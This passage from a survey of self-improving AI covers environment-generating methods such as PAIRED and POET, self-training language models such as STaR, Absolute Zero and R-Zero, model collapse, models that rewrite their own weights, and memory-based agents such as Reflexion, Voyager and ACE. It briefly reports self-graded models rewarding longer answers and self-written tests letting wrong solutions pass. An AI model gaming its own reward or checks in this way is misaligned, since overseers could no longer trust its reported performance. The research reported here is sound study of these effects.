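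The last result is surprising, since building shelters was the agents' best-known skill. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents had learned their skills in a form that was hard to separate and reuse. A long sequence of new strategies is therefore not good evidence of growing general ability, which has to be tested separately. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that this version of the game probably allows no strategies beyond the six.

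### PAIRED: measuring difficulty by regret

POET's filter relied on hand-set score limits for one kind of obstacle course. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, looked for a measure of difficulty that adjusts itself. Random mazes rarely contain interesting structures, and a program rewarded whenever the agent fails can make the maze impossible by walling off the goal.

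Their method, PAIRED, trains three networks. One designs environments, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, try to solve them. Researchers want to train the protagonist, and the antagonist provides a comparison. The designer's reward is the regret, the difference between the total rewards U that the two agents earn in the same environment:

$$\text{Regret} = U(\text{antagonist}) - U(\text{protagonist})$$

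The designer and the antagonist train to increase regret, and the protagonist trains to reduce it. Suppose an agent earns up to 1 point for reaching the goal, and less if it takes longer:

| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| One wall to walk around | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Long, winding maze | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Goal behind a closed wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

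The designer gets no reward for the open room or the impossible maze. It gets the most for the single wall, because that is the easiest maze that one agent handles well and the other does not. Once the protagonist learns to walk around walls, the regret there falls toward zero and the designer has to produce something harder. Dennis and colleagues let both agents try each maze several times and subtracted the protagonist's average result from the antagonist's best, which made the measure of regret less noisy.

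PAIRED estimates regret by comparing the protagonist with another learner, the antagonist, rather than with the best possible agent. A solvable maze that defeats both agents therefore gets the same regret estimate as an impossible one. Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist's policy minimises its worst-case regret if the three networks reach an equilibrium in which the designer and antagonist jointly make their best response to the protagonist. They note that training may not reach such an equilibrium.

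They then tested the agents on mazes that people had designed and that none of the agents had trained on. Each method had 50 trials per maze, ten for each of five training runs:

| Training environments | Success in "Labyrinth" | Success in "Maze" |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Designed to make the agent fail | 10% | 0% |
| Random | 0% | 0% |

PAIRED's advantage is clear, although its agents still failed most of the time. The researchers also tested a method with populations of designers and agents, their closest approximation to POET. Its agents learned to solve mazes only about as complex as those solved by agents trained on random mazes. This is weak evidence about POET itself, because the approximation lacked POET's filter for difficulty. Later methods also choose training tasks by regret or by how much an agent can still learn from them. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong,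 Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes similar methods that adapt tasks to language-model agents.

### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, combined these lines of work into a single research programme. Jeff Clune, one of the senior researchers behind POET, contrasted two ways to reach general AI, by which he roughly meant AI at least as smart as humans. In the "manual" approach, researchers discover the necessary components one by one and later fit them together. He thought the second step would be extremely hard, because there may be hundreds of components that interact in unpredictable ways. The alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, which learns as much of the design as possible. It has three "pillars":

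- learning the architecture, or how the parts of a network connect;
- learning the learning algorithm;
- generating the environments in which agents learn.

AutoML-Zero, published the following year, worked on the first two together. POET was an early attempt at the third, generated environments, which Clune considered the hardest and least studied.

Clune's first argument draws on the history of computer vision. Researchers first wrote programs by hand, then let programs learn to combine hand-designed features, and from about 2012 let networks learn the features too, with better results. He expected the design of learning systems to shift from hand design to learning in the same way. His second argument is that Darwinian evolution, a process of this kind, has already produced human intelligence from very simple beginnings. He thought the generating approach would probably succeed first,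 partly because it can easily use growing computing power, but he was very uncertain.

The second argument shows that the approach is possible, but not that anyone has enough computation to carry it out. Evolution used what Clune calls "unfathomable" amounts of computation, and nobody knows how much of it a well-designed algorithm could avoid. The historical argument is stronger, but the vision systems learned from large collections of human-labelled photographs, and an algorithm that generates its own tasks has no comparable data showing which tasks are worth learning. Under Clune's three pillars, people would still have to decide what the generator can vary and what to reward.

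### Simulators, trials and transfer

In all of these experiments, people had already made those choices. POET could widen a gap or raise a stump, but only up to a fixed maximum, and it could not invent a new kind of obstacle, a new body for the walker or a new goal. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, reports that the original system still struggled to balance creativity with optimisation. In the maze experiments, PAIRED's designer could place only the walls, the goal and the agent's starting point, and in an experiment with a simulated hopping robot, it could only apply extra forces to the joints.

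The agents also needed far more experience than they could get in the physical world. With Baker and colleagues' standard settings, hide-and-seek agents needed 132 million episodes, or about 32 billion time steps, to learn to lock the ramps away. A robot taking ten steps per second would need about 100 years to complete that many. A person playing ten games of Go a day would need nearly 8,000 years to play the 29 million games in AlphaGo Zero's longer run.

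Most of what the agents learned was useful only in the worlds where they learned it. PAIRED's maze tests used new layouts but the same kind of grid, and the hide-and-seek agents gained little even on other tasks with the same boxes and ramps. AutoML-Zero's programs transferred better, probably because a learning algorithm can train from scratch on new data, while a trained network depends on what its training world contained. An agent from POET or hide-and-seek could not have repaired a date parser, because its simulator contained no language or code.

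## Language models trained on their own output, 2022 to 2026

A language model can attempt almost any written task, and some of its attempts will be good. Since 2022, researchers have turned such attempts into training data with a simple loop:

1. The model generates several answers to each of many problems.
2. A filter or a reward separates the better answers from the worse ones.
3. Training makes the better answers more likely, which changes the model's weights.
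4. The updated model starts again.

AlphaGo Zero improved in much the same way, but the rules of Go determined who had won. Most written tasks have no such rules, so these methods differ mainly in how they separate good answers from bad ones. Surveys mostly class the methods as model-centric.

### From answer keys to the model's own judgement

Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, the "Self-Taught Reasoner", in 2022. The method requires questions with known answers. A language model writes out its reasoning before answering each question, and STaR then fine-tunes the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers.

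This filter yields nothing for questions that the model always gets wrong. For those, STaR gave the model the correct answer as a hint and prompted it for an explanation. For example, a model that had worked out 17 × 6 as 92 would be given 102, and might write that 10 × 6 is 60, 7 × 6 is 42, and the sum is 102. STaR then trained the model on this explanation as if it had been written without the hint.

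Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, using a model with 6 billion parameters (weights). The model scored 72.5% with the hints and 68.8% without them, compared with 60.0% when trained to answer directly. Each round of training restarted from the original model, so only the collected reasoning carried over. STaR checked only the final answer, so it could keep bad reasoning that reached the right option by luck. It discarded wrong solutions, but Liu and colleagues describe a successor, V-STaR, that used them to train a model to judge solutions.

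Two methods from 2024 did not need an answer key. Zixiang Chen and colleagues proposed SPIN, which trains a model to prefer human-written responses to those of its own previous version. SPIN needs no grading, but it still needs the human responses, and the model stops improving once its own responses are indistinguishable from them.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Weizhe Yuan and colleagues had a model grade its own answers out of five and then trained it to prefer its highest-graded answers to its lowest-graded ones. Another model compared its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, and its win rate rose from 9.9% for the first version to 20.4% for the third. Its answers also more than doubled in length, and model judges tend to favour long answers. A model that grades itself may also reward mistakes it fails to detect. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) point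 out that a model's evaluation ability limits every method in which it provides its own reward.

### Absolute Zero: coding tasks with a built-in check

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, let the model write the tasks but left the checking to a Python interpreter. Each task involves a program, an input and the output that the program produces from it. One model alternates between proposing tasks and solving them. Suppose it proposes a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates, with the input [3, 1, 3]. The interpreter runs the program and gets [1, 3]. This can become a task of three types:

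- **Deduction:** the solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- **Abduction:** the solver sees the program and the output, and has to find an input that fits. Here [1, 3] is as good as [3, 1, 3], because the interpreter checks only what comes out.
- **Induction:** the solver sees some input-output pairs and a short description, and writes a program that must also work for further pairs that it has not seen.

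The system discards programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs when run twice. It stores the valid tasks, and each time it shows the proposer a few of them and asks for something different. The only example people supplied was a function that returns its input unchanged.

The proposer's reward depends on r̄, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

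A task that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts gives the proposer a reward of 0.75, and one that it gets right in six gives 0.25. Like PAIRED's maze designer, the proposer gets no reward for trivial or impossible tasks. The reward is highest for the hardest tasks that the solver can still sometimes solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

The average score of a coding model with 7 billion parameters rose from 56.6 to 61.6 on three coding benchmarks and from 23.9 to 39.1 on six mathematics benchmarks, although its training included no benchmark problems from either field. Its overall average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 curated problems. Gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. A Llama model with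 8 billion parameters gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on curated mathematics problems. It also occasionally produced reasoning that Zhao and colleagues found concerning.

"Zero data" describes only this stage of training, because the models had already learned from a lot of human code and mathematics. Some of the gain probably came from using that knowledge better. In mathematics, Absolute Zero raised the general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model's score by 10.9 points, while the version its developers had trained to follow instructions scored 9.5 points higher than the same starting model.

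### R-Zero: majority votes as answers

A code interpreter can't supply the answer to every mathematics question, so *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a vote instead. It starts with two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct.

If p̂ is the share of answers that match the most common one, the Challenger's reward for a question is

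$$r = \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac12\right| - \frac{|C|}{B}\right)$$

where B is the number of questions in the batch and |C| is the number of similar questions in it, including this one. If five of ten answers agree and 32 of 128 questions are similar, the reward is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Without the deduction for repetition, the two methods' rewards compare as follows:

| Attempts out of ten that are correct (Absolute Zero) or agree (R-Zero) | Absolute Zero's proposer | R-Zero's Challenger |
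|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero can reward very hard tasks because the interpreter computes the correct answer even if the solver almost never finds it. In R-Zero, low agreement among the solver's answers may mean that the question is ambiguous or that the most common answer is wrong.

Each round first trains the Challenger, which then generates 8,000 questions. The Solver trains on those for which three to seven of the ten answers agree, with a reward of 1 for matching the majority answer and 0 otherwise. Both copies learn by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores a group of outputs and makes those above the group's average more likely.

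Over three rounds, the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.9 for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 48.6 to 53.7 for one with 8 billion. (The abstract gives a slightly smaller gain for the first model.) Questions from an untrained Challenger still produced about a third of the smaller model's gain and two thirds of the larger one's, with scores of 45.0 and 52.1. Human-labelled problems alone brought the smaller model to about 50.5. Using R-Zero first and human labels afterwards worked best, with a gain of 2.35 points over the labels alone.

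The votes became less reliable as training went on. Huang and colleagues checked samples of the 4-billion-parameter model's labels with two stronger models, GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Round | Average mathematics score | Labels correct according to GPT-4o | Labels correct according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 79% | 71% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 69% | 56% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63% | 49% |
| 4 | 46.5 | not reported | 42% |

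The checkers can make mistakes too, but both found a steep decline. The questions were getting harder. The Solver from the first round answered 59% of that round's questions correctly, but only 47% of the third round's. On harder questions the majority answer is wrong more often, and training then rewards the wrong answer.

Label errors do not fully explain why performance eventually fell. A model with 0.6 billion parameters began to decline after the first round, when 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when only 49% of its labels were correct. Results were worse when the two roles shared one set of weights. Performance then peaked after the first round, and only 33% of labels were correct by the third.

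Later variants may keep improving for more rounds. *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models that also process images, reports that scores were still rising after five rounds. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge that trains along with the Challenger and Solver, so that the method can also handle tasks without checkable answers. The method relies on a predefined set of preference pairs.

### Model collapse

Huang and colleagues suspect that R-Zero also suffered from model collapse, the loss of quality and variety when models train on the output of earlier models. This can happen even when every step is done correctly. In a simple statistical example, each generation draws ten numbers from the previous generation's normal distribution and fits a new one to them by maximum likelihood. Ten draws tend to miss the extremes, so each fitted variance is on average 10% smaller than the one before. After 20 generations,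 the expected variance is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the original.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported a similar effect in language models in *Nature* in 2024. They fine-tuned a small model on Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned each later model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The decline was much smaller when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text.

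In these experiments, new synthetic data mostly replaced the old data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens if the data accumulate instead. For linear regression, with E₁ as the first model's test error, the error of generation *n* is

$$E_n = nE_1 \;\;\text{(replace)}, \qquad E_n = E_1\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \le \frac{\pi^2}{6}E_1 \;\;\text{(accumulate)}$$

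After 20 generations, the error is 20 times the original if new data replace the old, but only 1.6 times if all the data are kept. Language models showed the same pattern in experiments. Keeping old data limits the increase in error but doesn't prevent it, and it makes each round of training larger.

Verification can do more because it adds information. If an interpreter rejects nine wrong answers and accepts one right answer, the training set is more accurate than the model's raw output. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues found in 2024 that even an imperfect checker can prevent collapse if it selects well enough. This may make STaR and Absolute Zero less prone to collapse than R-Zero, which checks the Solver's answers only against one another and writes a new set of questions every round. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's loop but shows the Challenger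 a few examples written by people and mixes human-written questions into the training.

Even with a correct checker, though, if nearly all the accepted solutions use one approach, the model can lose the ability to use others while its score goes up.

### Does the training add new abilities?

Yang Yue and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Absolute Zero, raised a broader objection in 2025. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model already produces at least occasionally, so it might make existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. To test this, they measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

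Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems. With 256 attempts, it will almost certainly solve both. Training then raises its chance on the first problem to 60% and lowers its chance on the second to zero:

| | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 99% |
| After training | 30% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models overtook them when given many attempts. Most of the trained models' solutions were ones the original models could already produce. By contrast, learning from a stronger model's solutions let a model solve problems it could not solve before.

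A model that solves a problem on the first attempt is much more useful than one that needs 256 attempts, especially when nobody can tell which of the 256 answers is right. The finding is still a serious problem for the idea that such a loop could run indefinitely, because a model that only gets better at picking solutions it can already produce will eventually run out of them.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied with *ProRL* (2025), which suggested that earlier training runs had been too short and too narrow. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the original was weak. In mathematics, where it was already strong, pass@k at high *k* improved little or fell, much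 as Yue and colleagues had found.

Lifan Yuan and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning can also teach a model to combine skills. They first taught a model individual functions for transforming text and then rewarded it for correctly applying two in a row. The model also learned to handle longer combinations, which fine-tuning on correct examples did not teach it to do. A new combination of old skills is arguably a new ability.

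Also in 2025, Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue trained models from scratch on artificial problems, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only if the earlier training had left room for improvement and the tasks were just beyond what the model could do reliably. This finding fits both Yang Yue and colleagues' results and *ProRL*'s, and it is a good reason to reward a proposer for tasks of the right difficulty. The ceiling therefore seems to depend on the tasks and the starting model. Absolute Zero's benchmark results don't show whether it got past the ceiling, because they count only one answer per problem.

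### SEAL: learning to write training data

A model can also learn something new from outside information. SEAL, the method in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trains a model to turn such information into useful training data. The model reads a text or a few examples and writes a "self-edit", which contains data for fine-tuning and sometimes settings such as the learning rate.

SEAL has two nested loops. The inner loop fine-tunes the weights θ on a self-edit SE and tests the resulting weights θ′ on questions τ:

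$$\theta' = \text{SFT}(\theta, SE), \qquad r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \theta' \text{ does better on } \tau \text{ than } \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning. The outer loop then trains the model to write more self-edits like those that earned a reward, which in Han and colleagues' terms is training the improver.

In the first experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters had to learn facts from short passages and then answer questions without seeing the passages again. Each self-edit was a list of the passage's implications. For example, if a passage said that a bridge opened in 1932 after six years of construction, the model might add that work began in 1926. For each passage, the outer loop reinforced only the best of five self-edits.

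| Training data | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and implications from the untrained model | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications from GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and implications from SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Writing out implications helped a lot in both cases. Learning to write better implications added 7.3 points with single passages but only 2.8 with 200 passages, a setting closer to ordinary use.

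The second experiment used visual puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), where the self-edit specified how to vary the examples and how to train on them. The success rate of self-edits rose from 20% to 72.5%. Zweiger and colleagues tested only five self-edits for each of eight puzzles, and they had chosen puzzles that a hand-designed configuration could solve.

Scoring a single self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds because it required fine-tuning and testing a model. Each passage also needed questions with known answers. Although SEAL learned how to make updates, it did not solve catastrophic forgetting, and the model's accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell as it trained on new ones.

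### Models that edit their own weights

In SEAL, the model writes the data, but an optimiser still calculates how each weight changes. Fan, He and colleagues removed the optimiser in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, published on 19 November 2026. In their method, which they call self-rewriting, a model inspects its weights and writes code that changes them directly.

A session begins with a report on the model's answers to practice problems in mathematics. The model can then run code up to 200 times and use up to 20 batches of test runs, which show how it answers with and without its edit or reveal its hidden states, the internal vectors that its layers compute. The software blocks gradients and optimisers. One tool applies the edit

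$$W \leftarrow W - \alpha\, u u^{\top} W$$

where W is a matrix of weights, *u* is a direction of length 1 in the hidden state, and α is a fraction. With α = 0.05, a matrix that used to write a value of 10 along *u* now writes 9.5.

The main experiments used an open model with 27 billion parameters. In one session, 80.5% of its answers reached the length limit before finishing, but 96% of the finished answers were correct. The model compared its hidden states for 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers. It first tried weakening the difference between them in late layers, but tests showed that this did harm. It then removed 5% of the difference in layer 8, which raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 58.3%.

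In a second version of the experiment, the software tested each edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions. The best of the three submitted edits raised accuracy by 6.6 points, to 63.8%, and another raised it by 4.0 points. The best edit increased one setting, the time-step bias, by the same amount in every layer of one type.

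With this edit, fewer answers hit the length limit before they were finished. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached the limit. Breaking such loops is an improvement that requires no extra computation per answer, but it probably lets the model finish reasoning it could already do rather than teaching it new mathematics. Every session started from the original weights, so the edits did not build on each other.

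Fan and colleagues also damaged a copy of the model by overwriting eight rows of one matrix with noise, which cut its accuracy from 58.5% to zero. The undamaged model found the damaged matrix without being told where to look. It then capped extreme values in that matrix and 19 others, which raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%. Repairing only the damaged matrix would have raised it to 55.0%.

Smaller models from the same family failed both tasks. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edits, and the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models broke themselves by adding random noise. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, but they tested each smaller model in only one session per task.

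In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) had each edited model write the next edit. In every generation, a 27-billion-parameter model wrote eight candidate edits in separate sessions. The software scored them on 500 hidden problems and merged the best one into the weights if it beat the current model. The first four generations raised the score on those problems by 1.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.7 points, and the fifth produced no gain.

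Picking the best of eight candidates on the same 500 problems favours lucky ones. On another 500 problems not used for selection, the average score rose by less, from 76.30% to 77.75%. The share of problems solved at least once in four attempts rose from 82.6% to 84.8%, or 11 more problems. Yue and colleagues found the opposite, a narrowing of the range of problems solved, but four attempts are too few to show much about how many problems the model could solve with many more attempts.

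Zhang and Li write that the editor improves together with the model it edits. To test this, they would need to compare their results with a run in which the original model wrote all the edits.

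## Agents that learn through prompts, memory and skills, 2023 to 2026

An agent can also improve while its weights stay fixed, through changes to its prompt, notes or stored code. The saved lesson about dates is an example. This approach suits models whose developers sell access but keep the weights private.

### ReAct and Reflexion

Many of these agents run a loop introduced in *ReAct* (2022). An ordinary agent chooses from a set of actions A, such as opening a drawer or running a search. ReAct enlarges the set to

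$$\hat{A} = A \cup \mathcal{L}$$

where 𝓛 is the space of language. The agent can therefore also write down a thought. A thought changes nothing in the environment, but the model reads it before choosing the next action. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later argued that ReAct's success at planning came mostly from worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the test tasks. In any case, ReAct keeps nothing from one attempt to the next.

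Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, added a memory:

1. The agent attempts the task.
2. An evaluator judges the attempt.
3. If it failed, a language model reads the trajectory and writes a reflection on what went wrong and what to do instead.
4. The agent stores the reflection, keeping at most the last three.
5. The environment resets, and the agent tries again with the reflections in its prompt.

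In one household task simulated in text, an agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It took the mug from desk 1, overlooked the lamp on the same desk, and then tried to use a lamp at desk 2, where there was none. The agent wrote in its reflection that the lamp was on desk 1, and its second attempt succeeded. With up to 12 rounds of retries, Reflexion solved 130 of 134 such tasks. Agents that retried without reflections stopped improving after six or seven rounds.

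The best-known result was in programming, where GPT-4 with Reflexion solved 91.0% of the Python problems in HumanEval, a record at the time, compared with 80.1% for GPT-4 alone. The feedback came from running up to six unit tests that the model had written itself, so the result depended on how good those tests were. Among solutions that passed the tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% were wrong on another benchmark, MBPP. Reflexion scored 77.1% on MBPP, slightly below GPT-4 alone.

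Shinn and colleagues also tested their method with one part removed at a time, using 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 alone solved 60%, as did a version with tests but no reflections. A version with reflections but no tests solved 52%, and the full method solved 68%. Each eight-point difference is only four problems, but the results suggest that the agent needed both a reliable sign of failure and an explanation of it.

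Reflexion's notes were mostly useful for retrying the same task. A note about the lamp on desk 1, for example, doesn't help in a different room.

### Can a model correct itself without feedback?

In Reflexion's question-answering experiments, the agent learned after each attempt whether its answer matched the correct one. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, examined what happens without that information. They had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. In a second version, they used the answer key to stop as soon as the model was right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and in CommonsenseQA:

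| Model and test | First answer | One unaided revision | Two unaided revisions | Up to two revisions, with answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Scores could not fall because the answer key was used to keep the model from revising correct answers. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so guessing at random among the options not yet tried would have raised GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to about 88% in two rounds. The reported 89.7% is therefore little evidence of self-correction.

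When GPT-3.5 revised its answers without an answer key, it changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not reliably judge their own reasoning. They also found that some of the gains reported for Self-Refine came from a vague first prompt. In one task, the model had to write a text that included a list of concepts. When the first prompt stated this requirement clearly, the text covered 81.8% of the concepts, compared with 67.0% after Self-Refine's revisions. Revising the text produced by the clearer prompt lowered coverage to 75.1%.

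*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argued the opposite, that models can correct their own answers without outside feedback. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) treats models' failure to correct their own errors as a "blind spot" that developers can address. The 2023 figures also don't reflect current models, which developers now often train to check their work as they reason.

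In practice, researchers have responded by giving the critic outside evidence, which Huang and colleagues themselves recommended. They cited work in which models repaired code better after seeing the results of running it, and corrected answers better with search engines and calculators. If the date-fixing agent only rereads its patch, it may see nothing wrong, but a failing test gives it new information that the patch doesn't work.

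### Voyager's library of working code

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, built an agent that stores programs instead of notes. It plays Minecraft, a game with no fixed goal in which players gather materials and craft better and better tools. GPT-4 does most of the work:

1. It proposes a new task that should not be too hard, given the agent's possessions, surroundings, and past successes and failures.
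2. It writes a program for the task, with the five most relevant programs from the library in its prompt. Running the program produces errors and messages, for example that a stone shovel needs two more sticks.
3. A separate copy of GPT-4 checks the agent's state to see whether the task is complete. If not, it suggests a correction, and the first copy revises the program. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moves on to another task.

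When the check succeeds, Voyager saves the program with a description for finding it later, and new programs can build on saved ones. A language model makes the check, but unlike the models in Huang and colleagues' experiments, it can use evidence such as the agent's inventory. It still makes mistakes, such as not recognising spider string as a sign that the agent has beaten a spider.

In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other agents. It made a wooden tool after six rounds on average, compared with 92 for AutoGPT, a popular agent that splits goals into subgoals. Only Voyager made a diamond tool, in one of three runs. These comparisons somewhat overstate Voyager's advantage, because Wang and colleagues had to adapt the other agents to Minecraft, and AutoGPT had neither the automatic choice of tasks nor the self-check. AutoGPT's three runs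 also varied so much that the ratio of 92 to six is very imprecise.

The ablations, which remove or replace one component at a time, are more informative. Choosing tasks at random cut the number of items found by 93%, and removing the self-check cut it by 73%. Without the library, progress levelled off in the later stages. Wang and colleagues then put the agents in a new world with no possessions and gave them four new tasks, with three attempts at each. The table shows successes, with the average number of rounds in brackets:

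| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 3 (19) | 3 (18) | 3 (21) | 3 (18) |
| Voyager without its library | 2 (36) | 3 (30) | 3 (27) | 3 (26) |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 1 (39) | 1 (30) | 0 | 2 (30) |
| AutoGPT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Voyager succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts even without its library of stored programs, so the library mainly made it faster. The library also helped another agent, AutoGPT, although AutoGPT still failed most of the time.

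### GEPA: evolving prompts

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, applied the evolutionary loop to an agent's instructions. GEPA starts with a simple prompt and builds up a pool of variants:

1. It picks a prompt from the pool and runs the agent on a few training tasks.
2. It collects the scores and any written feedback, such as error messages or a list of unmet requirements.
3. A language model reads the trajectories and feedback and rewrites the prompt to address the faults.
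4. If the new prompt does better on the same tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to the pool.

One prompt, originally a single line, told a system how to write the second of two searches for a question. GEPA replaced it with instructions to look for what the first search had missed. For example, if the first search had found the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the second search should be about the region. Random mutation would be very unlikely to produce such advice.

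GEPA chooses which prompt to edit from those that score best on at least one validation task. Suppose prompt A scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 on three tasks, and prompt B scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7. A has the higher average, but GEPA also keeps B because B is best on the third task. It picks A twice as often because A is best on two. On four benchmarks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always editing the prompt with the highest average.

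Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, the weight-training method that R-Zero used. With an open model of 8 billion parameters, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 45.2 to 54.9 with GEPA and to 48.9 with GRPO. GEPA used about 3,900 attempts per benchmark and GRPO used 24,000. GRPO did better on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, scoring 38% to GEPA's 32%. A prompt can include a description of a good search, but prompting may help a small model less with a long calculation.

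### ACE: small edits to a playbook

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, criticised GEPA and similar methods for favouring short, general prompts that leave out useful details. They also found that repeated rewriting can destroy an agent's notes. In one run on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens (pieces of words) and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no notes.

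The ACE method keeps a playbook of separate entries, each with an identifier, a short lesson, and counts of how often the agent marked it as helpful or harmful. One language model plays three roles: the Generator attempts the task, the Reflector extracts lessons from the result, and the Curator turns them into small edits. Ordinary code then merges the edits into the playbook, so the language model never rewrites the whole text.

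Suppose the date-fixing agent has two entries, one of which recommends running all the tests and the other reading 03/04 as March 4. It follows both, and a test fails because the customer meant 3 April. The Generator marks the first entry as helpful and the second as misleading. The Reflector finds that the agent had assumed an order it could have checked, and the Curator proposes a new entry. The playbook changes as follows:

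| Entry | Lesson | Helpful | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| test-04 | Run all the tests before submitting a patch. | 6 → 7 | 0 |
| date-01 | Read 03/04 as March 4. | 2 | 1 → 2 |
| date-02 (new) | Look for a sample date with a number above 12 to see whether the day or the month comes first. | 0 | 0 |

A complete rewrite might have merged all three entries into "test carefully and check date formats", losing the trick with numbers above 12. ACE can remove near-duplicates by comparing what entries mean, but date-01 stays until someone corrects or removes it.

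On AppWorld, ACE raised an agent's average score from 42.4 to 59.4, while GEPA reached 46.4. Without correct answers to learn from, ACE still reached 57.2, because the agent could see whether its code had worked. The agent had no such signal when labelling terms in financial documents. When ACE updated the playbook after each example, accuracy on that task rose from 70.7% to 76.7% with the correct answers, but fell to 67.3% without them. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that models need reliable feedback.

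### ReasoningBank: learning from an unreliable judge

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) found in *ReasoningBank* that an agent can learn from imperfect feedback. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded, without seeing the correct answer. It then extracts strategies from successes and warnings from failures. Each is stored as a memory with a title, a one-sentence description and the lesson itself, and the agent retrieves the most relevant memories for its next task.

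On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, ReasoningBank raised the success rates of three models by 4.6 to 8.3 percentage points. On WebArena's shopping tasks, the success rate was 46.5% with memories from successes alone and 49.7% when memories from failures were added. ReasoningBank also raised one model's success rate at repairing real software from 34.2% to 38.8%. The evidence for transfer across websites is much weaker, since ReasoningBank added only one or two successes on the 29 tasks that involved several sites.

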